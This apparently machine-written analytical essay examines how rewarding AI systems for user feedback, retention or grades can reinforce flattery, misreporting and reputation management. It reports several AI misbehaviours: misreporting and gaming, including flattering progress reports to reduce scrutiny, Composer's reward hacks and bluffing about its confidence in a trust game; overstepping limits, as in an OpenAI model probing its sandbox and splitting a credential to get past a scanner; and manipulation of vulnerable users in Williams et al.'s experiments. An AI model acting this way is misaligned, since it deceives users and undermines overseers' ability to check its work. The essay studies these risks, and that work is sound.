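*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on real users' responses. The company releases a version, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, and can release the next version about five hours later. In an A/B test, this reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.1% and increased the number of edits that stayed in the code by 2.3%. Users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit, so most of the feedback concerns recent work.

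Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and the reward function didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor changed the reward. This is reward hacking, meaning behaviour that earns reward without doing what the designer intended. According to Jackson and colleagues, the questions helped Composer by avoiding a penalty. Nothing suggests that they also made users judge Composer more favourably later.

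Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours before returning to the user and are adapting training to feedback on complete outcomes.

### A coding task with three check-ins

As in a rated conversation, the final grade on a long agent task can reinforce every action along the way, including tool calls and file edits. The agent's progress reports and requests for approval also matter because they can affect how closely someone checks the work.

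Suppose a supervisor asks an agent to move a shop's payment code to a new provider. The task takes six hours, with check-ins after two, four and five hours, and she grades the result at the end. After two hours, 37 of 40 tests pass, but refunds don't work.

| Check-in | Candid report | Flattering report | How the flattering report could reduce scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Refunds fail, cause unknown | Main work done, on schedule | She doesn't look at the refund code |
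| 4 hours | Refunds still fail, please review before merging | Ready to merge | She approves the merge without a second reviewer |
| 5 hours | Lists the refund cases that still need testing | Describes thorough tests of other parts | She checks only a few files in the final review |

Candid reports bring help, so suppose the refund bug survives to the end 50% of the time after candid reports and 80% after flattering ones. If the bug survives, the supervisor finds it 80% of the time after candid reports but only 30% after flattering ones, because she checks less. Finding it lowers the grade from 1 to 0.2. The expected grades are:

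Candid: 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68

Flattering: 1 − 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.81

The flattering reports earn a higher reward even though they leave more broken code. If the other numbers stay the same, they lose this advantage once she finds a surviving bug more than half the time after reading them. If a fixed set of hidden tests instead determines the grade and finds a surviving bug 95% of the time, whatever the agent reported, candid reports earn 0.62 and flattering ones 0.39. The agent's incentive to flatter therefore depends on whether its earlier reports can influence the final check.

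If the final grade is the only reward and γ is 1, the report at two hours gets the same credit as the code. With about 66 attempts of each kind, the difference between 0.81 and 0.68 would be twice its standard error. A real task would need more attempts, because many other things affect the grade.

The supervisor may check less for different reasons. If she reads that the main work is done, she may skip the refund code because she thinks it is finished. She then believes something false about the code but may have learned nothing about the agent. If she also stops checking unrelated files because the agent has seemed reliable so far, she is inferring a lasting trait, and the agent has a reputation in the economists' sense. The final grade would reinforce the flattering report in both cases. It could also reinforce accurate reports on small matters that make her less likely to check a false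 report later. Sobel's hostile adviser uses accurate reports in the same way.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a deployed model trained with rewards for entire runs, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. One bad tool call among hundreds hardly changes such a reward, so Cursor adds feedback at individual turns. The training software inserts a short hint where the model could have done better and records how the hint changes the model's next-token probabilities. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint.

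Cursor applied this to Composer's communication as well as its coding style. In the payment task, a hint to name every failing test could correct the report at two hours. But training would still include the reward for the whole run, so if flattering reports raised the final grade, that reward would work against the hint.

### What developers report about long-running agents

In 2026, developers described agents that broke rules, exploited tests and misreported what they had done. None of the cases below shows an agent misreporting its progress to get a more favourable judgement later.

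OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work alone for long periods. In one test, its instructions were to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the software that limited its access, and then submitted the results to GitHub.

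In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces, reassembled them at runtime, and told the user it was doing this to get around the scanner. An agent trying to protect its supervisor's good opinion would have had reason to leave that out. In both cases, a model circumvented restrictions and showed no sign of concern for later judgement.

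OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews its work as a whole sequence, because steps that look harmless one at a time can add up to something a user wouldn't approve. The monitor can also stop a session and alert the user. Because it judges new actions in light of earlier ones, early behavior could affect later verdicts. If a developer rewarded a model for satisfying such a monitor, training might reinforce reassuring early messages because they led to more lenient treatment later. OpenAI describes the monitor as a safeguard and doesn't mention using its verdicts as rewards.

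OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained them to do better. So if a progress report leaves out a requirement, the model may have forgotten it.

Cursor trained Composer 2.5 partly by deleting features from working software and asking the model to rebuild them. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to recover the details of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct a missing interface. These reward hacks helped it complete the immediate task, and Cursor doesn't report that the model tried to influence anyone's later judgement.

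The evidence closest to progress reporting concerns summaries of code. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a vendor's blog post, cites figures from Anthropic's system card, the developer's published report on a new model's tests. It gives a dishonest-summary rate of 4.6%, against 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary, also reports that honesty has improved, especially in agentic work. Both accounts are second-hand, but they suggest that misreporting was common in at least one model and is much less so in newer ones.

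The figures don't show why the older model misreported. It may have lost track of what had failed, or training may have rewarded good-sounding summaries, because a grader who believes a false summary gives a higher score immediately. Either could happen even if the summary never affected a later judgement.

A more informative test would give two copies of an agent the same failing task and ask each for an unscored progress report. One copy would be told that a reviewer will use the report to decide how closely to inspect the rest of its work. The other would be told that a fixed set of tests will determine its grade. If the copy expecting a reviewer hides more failures, the prospect of later inspection is affecting what it reports.

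## User return and long-term satisfaction as training and selection signals

The grade in the payment task can reinforce a report from four hours earlier, but it arrives before the supervisor decides whether to use the agent again. Companies that run AI assistants routinely record such decisions. Their user-level metrics include retention, active days per week, and self-reported satisfaction a month later. These metrics contain carry-over almost by definition, since people decide whether to return partly based on what happened last time. Whether a model learns to influence that decision depends on how the company uses the metric.

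### Three uses for a return visit

A company could check whether a user returns within a week of chatting with an assistant and use the result as a direct reward, giving every reply in that session 1 if she returns and 0 if she doesn't. The designer chooses how far back to apply the reward, perhaps over several sessions. The main obstacle is noise. If half of all users return anyway, and one way of replying raises that to 50.1%, the developer needs about two million examples with that kind of reply and two million without it before the difference is twice its standard error.

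The company could instead train a reward model to predict the return visit from the conversation and the latest reply, and reward the assistant for a high prediction. The score arrives immediately, so training can treat each reply separately and set γ to 0. The assistant still gets credit for a visit expected next week, just as it would from a rater who added expected goodwill to the first session's score. The incentive therefore extends as far ahead as the label the reward model learned to predict, which is a week for "returns within a week" and one message for "sends another message".

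A company can also use the return rate to decide which version to release, by running an A/B test and shipping the version that brings more people back. This needs far less data than using the return rate directly as a training reward, because a new version changes every reply at once. If all the changes together raise the return rate from 50% to 51%, about 20,000 users per version are enough to make the difference twice its standard error.

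| Use of the metric | What gets the credit | How far the credit reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reward | Each reply before the visit | As far back as the designer's sum of rewards extends |
| Target for a reward model | The reply being scored | One reply, credited with whatever later behaviour the label covers |
| Release test | The whole version | Everything the version did during the test, with no credit for single replies |

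### Chai's reward models

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), its researchers Irvine, Boubert and colleagues say that retention is the metric companies often want to optimize, but that it is expensive to measure because each user has to keep the same chatbot for the whole measurement period. They therefore trained reward models on behaviour they could observe within a conversation.

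The data came from 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a chatbot reply. One label recorded whether the user kept talking, usually for at least one or two more messages. A second recorded whether the user accepted the reply without pressing the button for a different one. A third label was positive only if both were true. Small reward models based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned to predict these labels.

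The researchers used the reward model to select replies without updating the chatbot's weights. For each message, the chatbot generated four candidate replies, and the software showed the user the one that the reward model scored highest.

Irvine and colleagues then gave separate groups of new users a chatbot with one of the three reward models, or with none, and followed them for 30 days. The changes below are relative to having no reward model:

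| The reward model predicts that the user | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Does both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

If 10 users in 100 would have come back on day 30 without a reward model, a 30.3% increase means about 13 did. The last two retention figures could differ only by chance, but the first is clearly lower.

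The reward model that produced the longest conversations had the smallest effect on retention. The model that predicted accepted replies hardly lengthened conversations but increased retention about twice as much. Irvine and colleagues write in their summary that conversations up to 70% longer translated into over 30% more retention, which suggests a closer link between length and retention than the results of this test support.

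None of the three labels rewards a return visit. In Chai's experiments, the researchers used retention only to compare whole systems. Suppose a user asks how to fix a bicycle brake. After a complete answer, she sends another message 30% of the time and comes back within a week 60% of the time. After an answer that gives only the first step, she sends another message 80% of the time but comes back within a week only 50% of the time. A reward model that predicts continued conversation would score the partial answer higher, while one that predicts return visits would score the complete answer higher.

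Ratings were also a poor guide to engagement. Users gave four stars, the maximum, to 84% of the replies they rated. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length, while one trained to predict ratings of at least three stars increased it by about 10%. Avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than finding the best ones. Adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%, so one version of a chatbot can also score higher than another on engagement because it is faster.

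### Meta's stand-ins for retention

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta used a similar approach to train the model itself in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They wanted a signal from Meta AI chatbot users that was common enough to learn from, clearly positive, and correlated with retention. They chose the heart emoji, which users attach to about one reply in a thousand. Users who gave hearts to a ten-percentage-point larger share of replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds. These are correlations, and people who already like chatbots may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

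Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined its score with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In an A/B test, giving this score a small weight increased hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight increased them by 28%. The larger weight also lowered the model's helpfulness score by 16%. The model's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

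Meta had chosen hearts as a signal partly for their link with retention, but the model also learned from them to say goodbye. Users often leave a heart as they close a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to get one. With the larger weight on hearts, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. The model also asked about half as many follow-up questions and sometimes ended conversations for no reason.

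Han and colleagues caution that retention can be much harder to predict from individual replies, and they list it as a goal for future work. They also suggest using the predicted number of hearts, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, to help decide whether to block a release. Across ten earlier versions, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts from users.

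*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from a later Meta project, describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The project's openly stated commercial aim is to improve two measures of engagement, breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of periods in a test during which a user is active, so it is close to a return rate. Depth is the total engagement of users who are active at all. Each A/B test lasts seven days.

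The training rewards have a much shorter horizon. The main one comes from trained annotators, who rank alternative replies by how engaging they are. Nie and colleagues also tried to predict several user reactions to the latest message. They kept two, a reply within ten minutes and a thumbs-up, and used them only to help choose examples for the model to imitate. The reinforcement learning stage then optimized one reply at a time, with the earlier conversation fixed.

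The team used breadth and depth to judge model versions and training methods. It switched to a different reinforcement learning algorithm because the new one produced more engagement in A/B tests. Continued use could therefore influence how the model was trained, although the training did not reward individual replies when users returned later. The team also kept first turns to at least 10% of its selected conversations because it considers first impressions critical.

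Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved both measures, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. The exception was version 12, where breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%, even though the reward model gave its replies an unusually high win rate of 70.7% over the previous version's on conversations from real users. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and they now try to keep this win rate below 65%.

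### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of user feedback involved both training and a release test. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

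In its longer post on the episode, OpenAI explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory, although OpenAI had no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy.

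The training signals in this account concern individual replies, so they could reinforce flattery without giving the model an incentive to build goodwill for later sessions. The same is true of users' choices between two answers. According to a reader's notes on the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on these choices, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Staff called this "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on it improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning.

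The release test then failed to stop the update. OpenAI normally gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These users seemed to like the new version, and the automated evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good.

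*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first, shorter post, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. The company said it was revising its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". The post doesn't define this measure or explain whether it would serve as a direct reward, a target for a reward model or a release test.

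Reporting by the New York Times suggests that using a longer-term measure might not have prevented sycophancy. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a version known internally as "HH" won the A/B tests because its users came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, but management approved it to prioritize engagement. Daily and weekly return rates had reportedly become key measures of success for ChatGPT.

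If this is right, a return metric favoured the version that OpenAI soon had to withdraw. OpenAI's two posts don't mention return rates, although the "usage patterns" in the longer one could include them. The tests also can't show whether users would have kept coming back over a longer period or grown tired of the flattery, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days, before anyone could find out.

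In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI says it cares more about whether people achieve what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It also says it pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and interprets a return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The company said it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. A separate OpenAI post, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, reports record numbers of daily and weekly users.

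These posts show that OpenAI tracks return visits, but not that return visits enter the training reward. The claim that return visits decided the April release comes from journalists. Meta has disclosed more, since Nie and colleagues describe choosing a training method based on its effect on engagement.

### Release tests as a weak optimizer

A company can select for retention without training for it. Each update to an assistant changes many behaviours besides the intended one. If the company tests its updates and ships only those that bring more people back, side effects that help retention will tend to survive and can accumulate over many updates, even if the developers didn't intend any of them. The tests then act as an outer loop around training, similar to population-based training.

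Some of the changes that pass the test will make the assistant more useful. Others might make it agree more readily, end every answer with another question, or bluff so that the user doesn't try a competitor. The test cannot distinguish the useful changes from the others.

When versions are selected by return rate, whether usefulness or flattery contributes more to the winner's gain depends on how much the candidates vary in each. Suppose the two have independent, normally distributed effects on the return rate across candidates, with standard deviations of 0.5 percentage points for usefulness and 1 point for flattery. Flattery then accounts for 80% of the expected gain in a version that beats the average, because its variance is four times as large (1 against 0.25). The variation could easily be this lopsided, since a friendlier tone is easier to produce than a real improvement in usefulness.

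However, release tests provide very little information. A decision to ship or reject an update gives at most one bit. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If it had chosen each from eight equally promising candidates, those choices would have given three bits per update, or 15 in total. By comparison, the reward model that predicted hearts learned from a million labelled replies. Release tests are therefore unlikely to produce a complicated strategy for keeping users, and A/B testing has probably not had a major influence on how models behave so far.

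Frequent tests of smaller changes, such as edits to a model's standing instructions, would add selection pressure. But tests take longer when the metric covers a longer period, so a company that runs 30-day tests one after another can make only about twelve choices a year. It can run tests in parallel, but each then needs its own group of users.

A release test can still do harm by favouring a behaviour that training has already produced. In April 2025, the test favoured a model that was already flattering. A test could likewise favour a model that keeps users coming back in order to stay in use.

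### Regret and dependence

The argument for long-term metrics is that the harm from flattery often appears later. A user who is told that her business plan is excellent may be pleased at first but angry six months later. An immediate thumbs-up records only her first reaction, while a later measure can reflect both.

Return rates favour candid advice over flattery only if enough users discover the problem with the flattering advice before the company measures retention. Suppose 60% of users come back after candid advice. After flattering advice, 66% of those who haven't discovered the problem come back, but only 30% of those who have. If 10% have discovered it when the company measures retention, the return rate after flattery is 62.4%, which is higher than after candid advice. If the company waits until 25% have discovered it, the rate falls to 57%, which is lower. The two rates are equal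 when one user in six has discovered the problem.

A user who gets bad advice will leave only if she also blames the assistant and has an alternative. If her business fails, she may blame the economy. People also sometimes return because an evaluator was lenient. Californian drivers went back to garages that had passed their cars at inspection, since they had got the result they wanted and had no reason to regret it.

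Attachment creates a different problem, because the user may never regret the behaviour that keeps her coming back. Fortune (2026) reported protests when OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o that February. OpenAI said 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used the model every day, which Fortune estimated could be about 100,000 people. Some users disliked the colder personality of its successor, GPT-5.2, which had more safeguards to discourage the kind of social relationships they had formed with GPT-4o.

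These users counted as successes on a retention metric, and they probably would have in a satisfaction survey too, since they were protesting to keep the product. Their attachment doesn't prove that GPT-4o harmed them, and some may have benefited from it. But OpenAI couldn't tell from either metric which users were better off.

The Decoder reports that the New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show that a retention metric caused the crises, but they make it harder to treat a return visit as a sign of usefulness. A return rate counts a person who comes back every night because a chatbot confirms her delusions the same as one who comes back for help with her accounts.

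Satisfaction surveys can reveal regret that return rates miss, for example when a user stays only because switching is inconvenient. But surveying only current users can overstate satisfaction. If flattery drives away 40 users in 100 and delights the other 60, satisfaction will look perfect unless the company also surveys the people who left.

Return rates can also penalize good work. A student who has learned enough Spanish no longer needs a tutor, and someone who has resolved a dispute with her landlord may have no more questions about it. OpenAI similarly says that less time in the product often means the product worked. If training directly rewarded an AI tutor for return visits, it could reinforce teaching a little less in each lesson.

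Measuring over a longer period may not help a user who is becoming dependent, because the habit can grow stronger over the extra months and each visit adds to the assistant's score.

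## Experiments on models that manage an evaluator's opinion

To test whether an assistant learns to exploit dependent users, researchers mostly simulate the users, because experiments on real people would be expensive and could harm them. Some train a model on the simulated users' ratings and look at what it learns. Others prompt a model with a situation where reputation matters, without training it, and record its choices.

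### Training on simulated users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already had safety training. They used four settings, with other language models playing the users:

| Setting | What the user brings | Turns | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
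| Therapy talk | A harmful habit, such as gambling, that she wants to continue | 1 | Encourage the habit |
| Booking help | A request for a ticket or table, but the booking tool fails | 2 | Claim that the booking worked, or talk her out of it |
| Advice on an action | Doubts about trying something harmful for the first time | 2 | Leave out the drawbacks so that she tries it |
| Political questions | A question that reveals her opinion | 1 | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

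Each round of training had four steps:

1. The model talked to users in many different opening situations, drawn from a pool of about 128,000.
2. The simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The software averaged the ratings within each conversation. It kept the best sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the worst sixteenth as bad ones, to imitate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.
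4. Training made every reply in the good conversations more likely and every reply in the bad ones less likely. The method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only these labels and no side-by-side comparisons.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. Before training, the model had shown almost none of it, except in some of the advice conversations. In one therapy conversation, the trained Llama model praised a pharmacist's plan to sell medication from work to pay for lottery tickets, and told her how to keep anyone from noticing. Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern of harmful behaviour during training.

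The therapy and political settings have only one turn, so the only reward there was an immediate rating. In the advice setting, the first reply can also raise later ratings, because the user may act on it and the simulation then gives her a pleasant experience. Since the whole conversation gets one average rating, training can favour playing down the risks even if a frank warning would have received a higher rating at first.

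That is impression management rather than reputation, because the user's mood has improved but the user has learned nothing about the assistant. Williams and colleagues admit that harmful actions turning out so well is unrealistic, but argue that a model could still find the users for whom they do, at least in the short term.

In the booking setting, the user can't see that the tool has failed, and the conversation ends before she can find out. A longer horizon might discourage the model from lying about the booking, since she would discover the lie when she arrived at the theatre, but it would do less to stop the model from talking her out of the trip.

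No reward carried over between sessions in any of these settings, and the simulated users didn't remember earlier conversations. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve, but they didn't test this.

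### Finding the users who reward manipulation

Most people who ask for help with an addiction would probably not reward an assistant for encouraging the addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population, in which only some users gave high ratings for harmful encouragement. The prompt included notes on each user, labelled as the assistant's memory. These notes suggested that the users who rewarded encouragement were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent.

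Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to give it to them and to behave appropriately with almost everyone else.

The notes can matter so much because a model may need strong evidence about a user before encouragement has the higher expected rating. Suppose users who want encouragement rate it 9 and candid advice 4, while other users rate encouragement 2 and candid advice 8. Encouragement then has the higher expected rating only if the chance that this user wants it is above about 55%. If 2% of users want encouragement, the model needs a clue about 59 times as common among them as among other users to reach that threshold. A stored note on someone's character could easily be that informative, but a single message might not be.

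The clue can be unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to encourage harm in those who liked red. Another version had no notes, and the users' opening messages differed only subtly. The model had difficulty telling the users apart in one turn but did so easily in two.

When the openings were identical, the model could learn about a user only during the conversation. In this setting, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded harmful behavior and in 20% of those with users who didn't.

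The model exploited a trait of the user that its prompt or the conversation revealed. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written the notes before training began, so the trained model had not earned the trust they described. The experiment therefore supports the earlier claim that a model with stored notes can learn to take advantage of trusting users even if training never rewards it for building trust.

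### Why the safeguards had limited effect

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

GPT-4o-mini then removed conversations that it judged harmful. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. The judge often failed to recognize this subtler behaviour as harmful. In the therapy and political settings, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

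The trained models often scored no worse than the original model on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the scores did not differ at all. Safety examples improved the benchmark scores without fixing the behaviour in therapy conversations. A developer who looked only at average scores could approve a model that treats a small group of users badly.

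Later work has taken up several of these questions. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that safety training can increase or decrease harmful behaviour, depending on how the training environment is designed. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies misalignment that emerges when models compete for audiences. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) covers how to measure and detect manipulation aimed at vulnerable users. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) uses training over several turns to make dialogue less deceptive.

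### A game about confidence and trust

The simulated users in these training experiments rate replies without forming a view of the assistant's character. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) focus on people's view of an agent's character. They solve a mathematical model of an agent whose goal is to have people delegate work to it, then compare a language model's choices with the solution.

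The game has two rounds. In the experiments, the user has a task each round that is worth 1 to her. She can do it herself, which always succeeds but takes effort she values at 0.50, or pay the agent 0.10 to try. The agent succeeds with probability 0.85 on an easy task and 0.15 on a hard one. It observes whether the task is easy or hard and reports either high or low confidence. It keeps the fee even if it fails. If the chance of success is p, delegating is worth p − 0.10 to the user and doing the task herself is worth 0.50, so she should delegate when p is above 0.60.

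She is unsure whether the agent is honest or strategic, and how able it is. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic one reports whatever brings in the most fees. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20% easy. She updates her beliefs about both traits after each round, but unless she delegates the task, she doesn't see whether the agent would have succeeded. Ely and Välimäki's motorists face the same limit, since they learn nothing about a mechanic nobody visits.

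Honest reporting can't be an equilibrium in this game. Suppose she expects even strategic agents to tell the truth. She then takes high confidence to mean that the task is easy, and attributes any failure to the 15% chance of bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore claim high confidence, collect the fee, and lose no trust when it fails.

In the last round, a strategic agent has no later fee to protect, so it always reports high confidence if the user delegates only after such a report. The user can still gain by accepting these reports if they are at least 1.8 times as likely to come from easy tasks as from bluffs on hard ones, because her chance of success is then at least 0.60. In the first round, the agent has to consider whether a bluff would lower her trust below that level.

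### Robust, fragile and exposed reputations

Arghal and colleagues divide the beliefs at which the user still accepts a high-confidence report into three regions. They ask what would happen to her trust if strategic agents bluffed on every hard task:

| Region | After a failure | After a success | When a strategic agent bluffs on every hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | She still trusts the agent | She still trusts it | Always |
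| Fragile | She stops trusting it | She still trusts it | When δ is above about 0.46 |
| Exposed | She stops trusting it | She stops trusting it | When δ is above 0.50 |

In Arghal and colleagues' model, δ works in the opposite direction to γ. They give the current fee a weight of δ and the next one a weight of 1 − δ, so a high δ means a more short-sighted agent. The nearest equivalent of γ is (1 − δ)/δ, which can be greater than 1 because the second round can stand for the rest of a longer relationship.

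Suppose the user thinks the agent is equally likely to be able or not. If she starts out 90% sure that it is honest, one failure lowers her belief to about 57%, and she would still accept its next high-confidence report, so its reputation is robust. If she starts at 50%, the same failure lowers her belief to 13% and she stops delegating, so its reputation is fragile.

The exposed region is tiny with these numbers. It includes agents that she considers probably honest but almost certainly of low ability. An honest agent of low ability would rarely report high confidence, so such a report makes her suspicious, and a success isn't enough to remove the suspicion.

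An agent with a fragile reputation has to weigh the current fee against the next one. If it bluffs on a hard task, it gets paid now but has an 85% chance of failing and losing the next fee. Bluffing every time pays if

δ > 0.85 × (1 − δ)

which is true when δ is above about 0.46. Below that threshold, the agent bluffs on some hard tasks. If it never bluffed, she would blame every failure on luck and bluffing would be free, but if it always bluffed, a failure would cost too much.

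The rate in between depends on her beliefs, not on δ, and is about 65% when both beliefs are one half. In some of these equilibria, a more patient agent bluffs just as often, but the user forgives failures more often. Holmstrom's manager, by contrast, works steadily harder as γ rises.

An agent with a robust reputation bluffs on every hard task, no matter how patient it is, because the user will still trust it after one failure. Unlike Sobel's adviser, it has no reason to wait until the stakes are large before lying.

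A strategic agent may also gain by reporting low confidence on an easy task, but only if the user thinks fewer than half of agents are honest and takes a low report to be at least as good a sign as a high one. Even then, the agent overstates its confidence on some hard tasks.

### How a language model played the game

Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The prompt explained the rules, gave the model its true chance of success and the user's current beliefs, and instructed it to maximize its fees. It also described the model as able and "strategic". The model had to state the fee it expected in each round after each possible report, and then choose a report. The researchers tested 25 combinations of beliefs with four values of δ and collected 3,999 valid answers. They recorded only first-round reports and did not play the second round.

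The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98% of those it would probably complete. It bluffed at least half the time in 75 of the 100 situations. The table gives its average bluffing rates on hard tasks, with the model's prediction in brackets:

| δ | Equivalent γ | Robust reputation | Fragile reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 55% (100%) | 57% (57%) |
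| 0.25 | 3 | 64% (100%) | 59% (57%) |
| 0.45 | 1.2 | 58% (100%) | 53% (57%) |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 75% (100%) | 69% (100%) |

Bluffing increased when δ was above the predicted threshold, as it should for a fragile reputation, but it increased just as much for a robust one, where the threshold should make no difference. The researchers tested only one value of δ above 0.46, so the increase could begin anywhere between 0.45 and 0.65. The close match for fragile reputations at lower values of δ is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the predicted rates for individual combinations of beliefs range from 14% to 93%, while the language model's rates were nearly the same for all of them.

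The fees the model said it expected suggest why it bluffed less than the theory predicts. On average, they implied a 68% chance that the user would accept a high-confidence report when she was certain to accept it. When a robust reputation guaranteed the next fee, the model expected only 44% of it. When its figures favoured one report, the model chose that report 95% of the time. It seems to have pursued the fees fairly competently but to have underestimated how much the user trusted it.

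How often the model bluffed depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With four other prompts, it bluffed on 62% to 86% of hard tasks. When one of these prompts asked only for a report, the user's belief in the model's honesty had almost no effect on bluffing. When the researchers also asked the model to predict what the user would do, it bluffed about 41 percentage points more often with the most trusting users than with the least trusting. This response to the user's trust is the behaviour that looks most like reputation management.

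### Overconfidence on real questions and the cost to users

In a second experiment, the model had to judge its own chance of success. It answered multiple-choice mathematics questions twice, once with a plain request for its confidence and once inside the game. In the plain version, its average confidence was 0.822 and its accuracy was 0.726, a gap of 0.096. Inside the game, the gap doubled to 0.192.

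The model's confidence also became less informative. In the plain version, it averaged 0.285 higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, but in the game the difference was only 0.139. Among answers given with at least 0.90 confidence, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 74.0%.

Arghal and colleagues then estimated how much the bluffing in the first experiment would harm a user who takes reports at face value. They applied the measured rates to the mathematical model and found that she would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how often the agent bluffs, 71% of that loss would remain.

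Suppose all agents are strategic, and easy and hard tasks are equally common. If an agent reports high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones, a task reported with high confidence has just under a 0.60 chance of success, so delegating it is not quite worth the fee. A user who understands this can avoid a loss by doing every task herself, but she then gives up the easy tasks that the agent would have done well, because she can't tell them from the hard ones.

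These losses come from a calculation without human participants. The calculation assumes that the user never delegates just to learn more about the agent. The loss also depends on the prompt, reaching 85% with the most harmful one.

### Reputation in a market of artificial experts

The user in the Confidence Game is a perfect reasoner, represented only by a description in the prompt and a formula in the analysis. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) instead had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 make all the decisions for both sides of simulated markets. In each market, four experts competed for four customers.

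Each customer has a small or a large problem, with equal probability, and only the experts can tell which. A cheap treatment fixes small problems and costs the expert 2. An expensive one fixes both kinds and costs the expert 6. The customer pays whether or not the treatment works, and receives 10 if it does and nothing if it doesn't. She can instead stay out of the market and receive 1.6.

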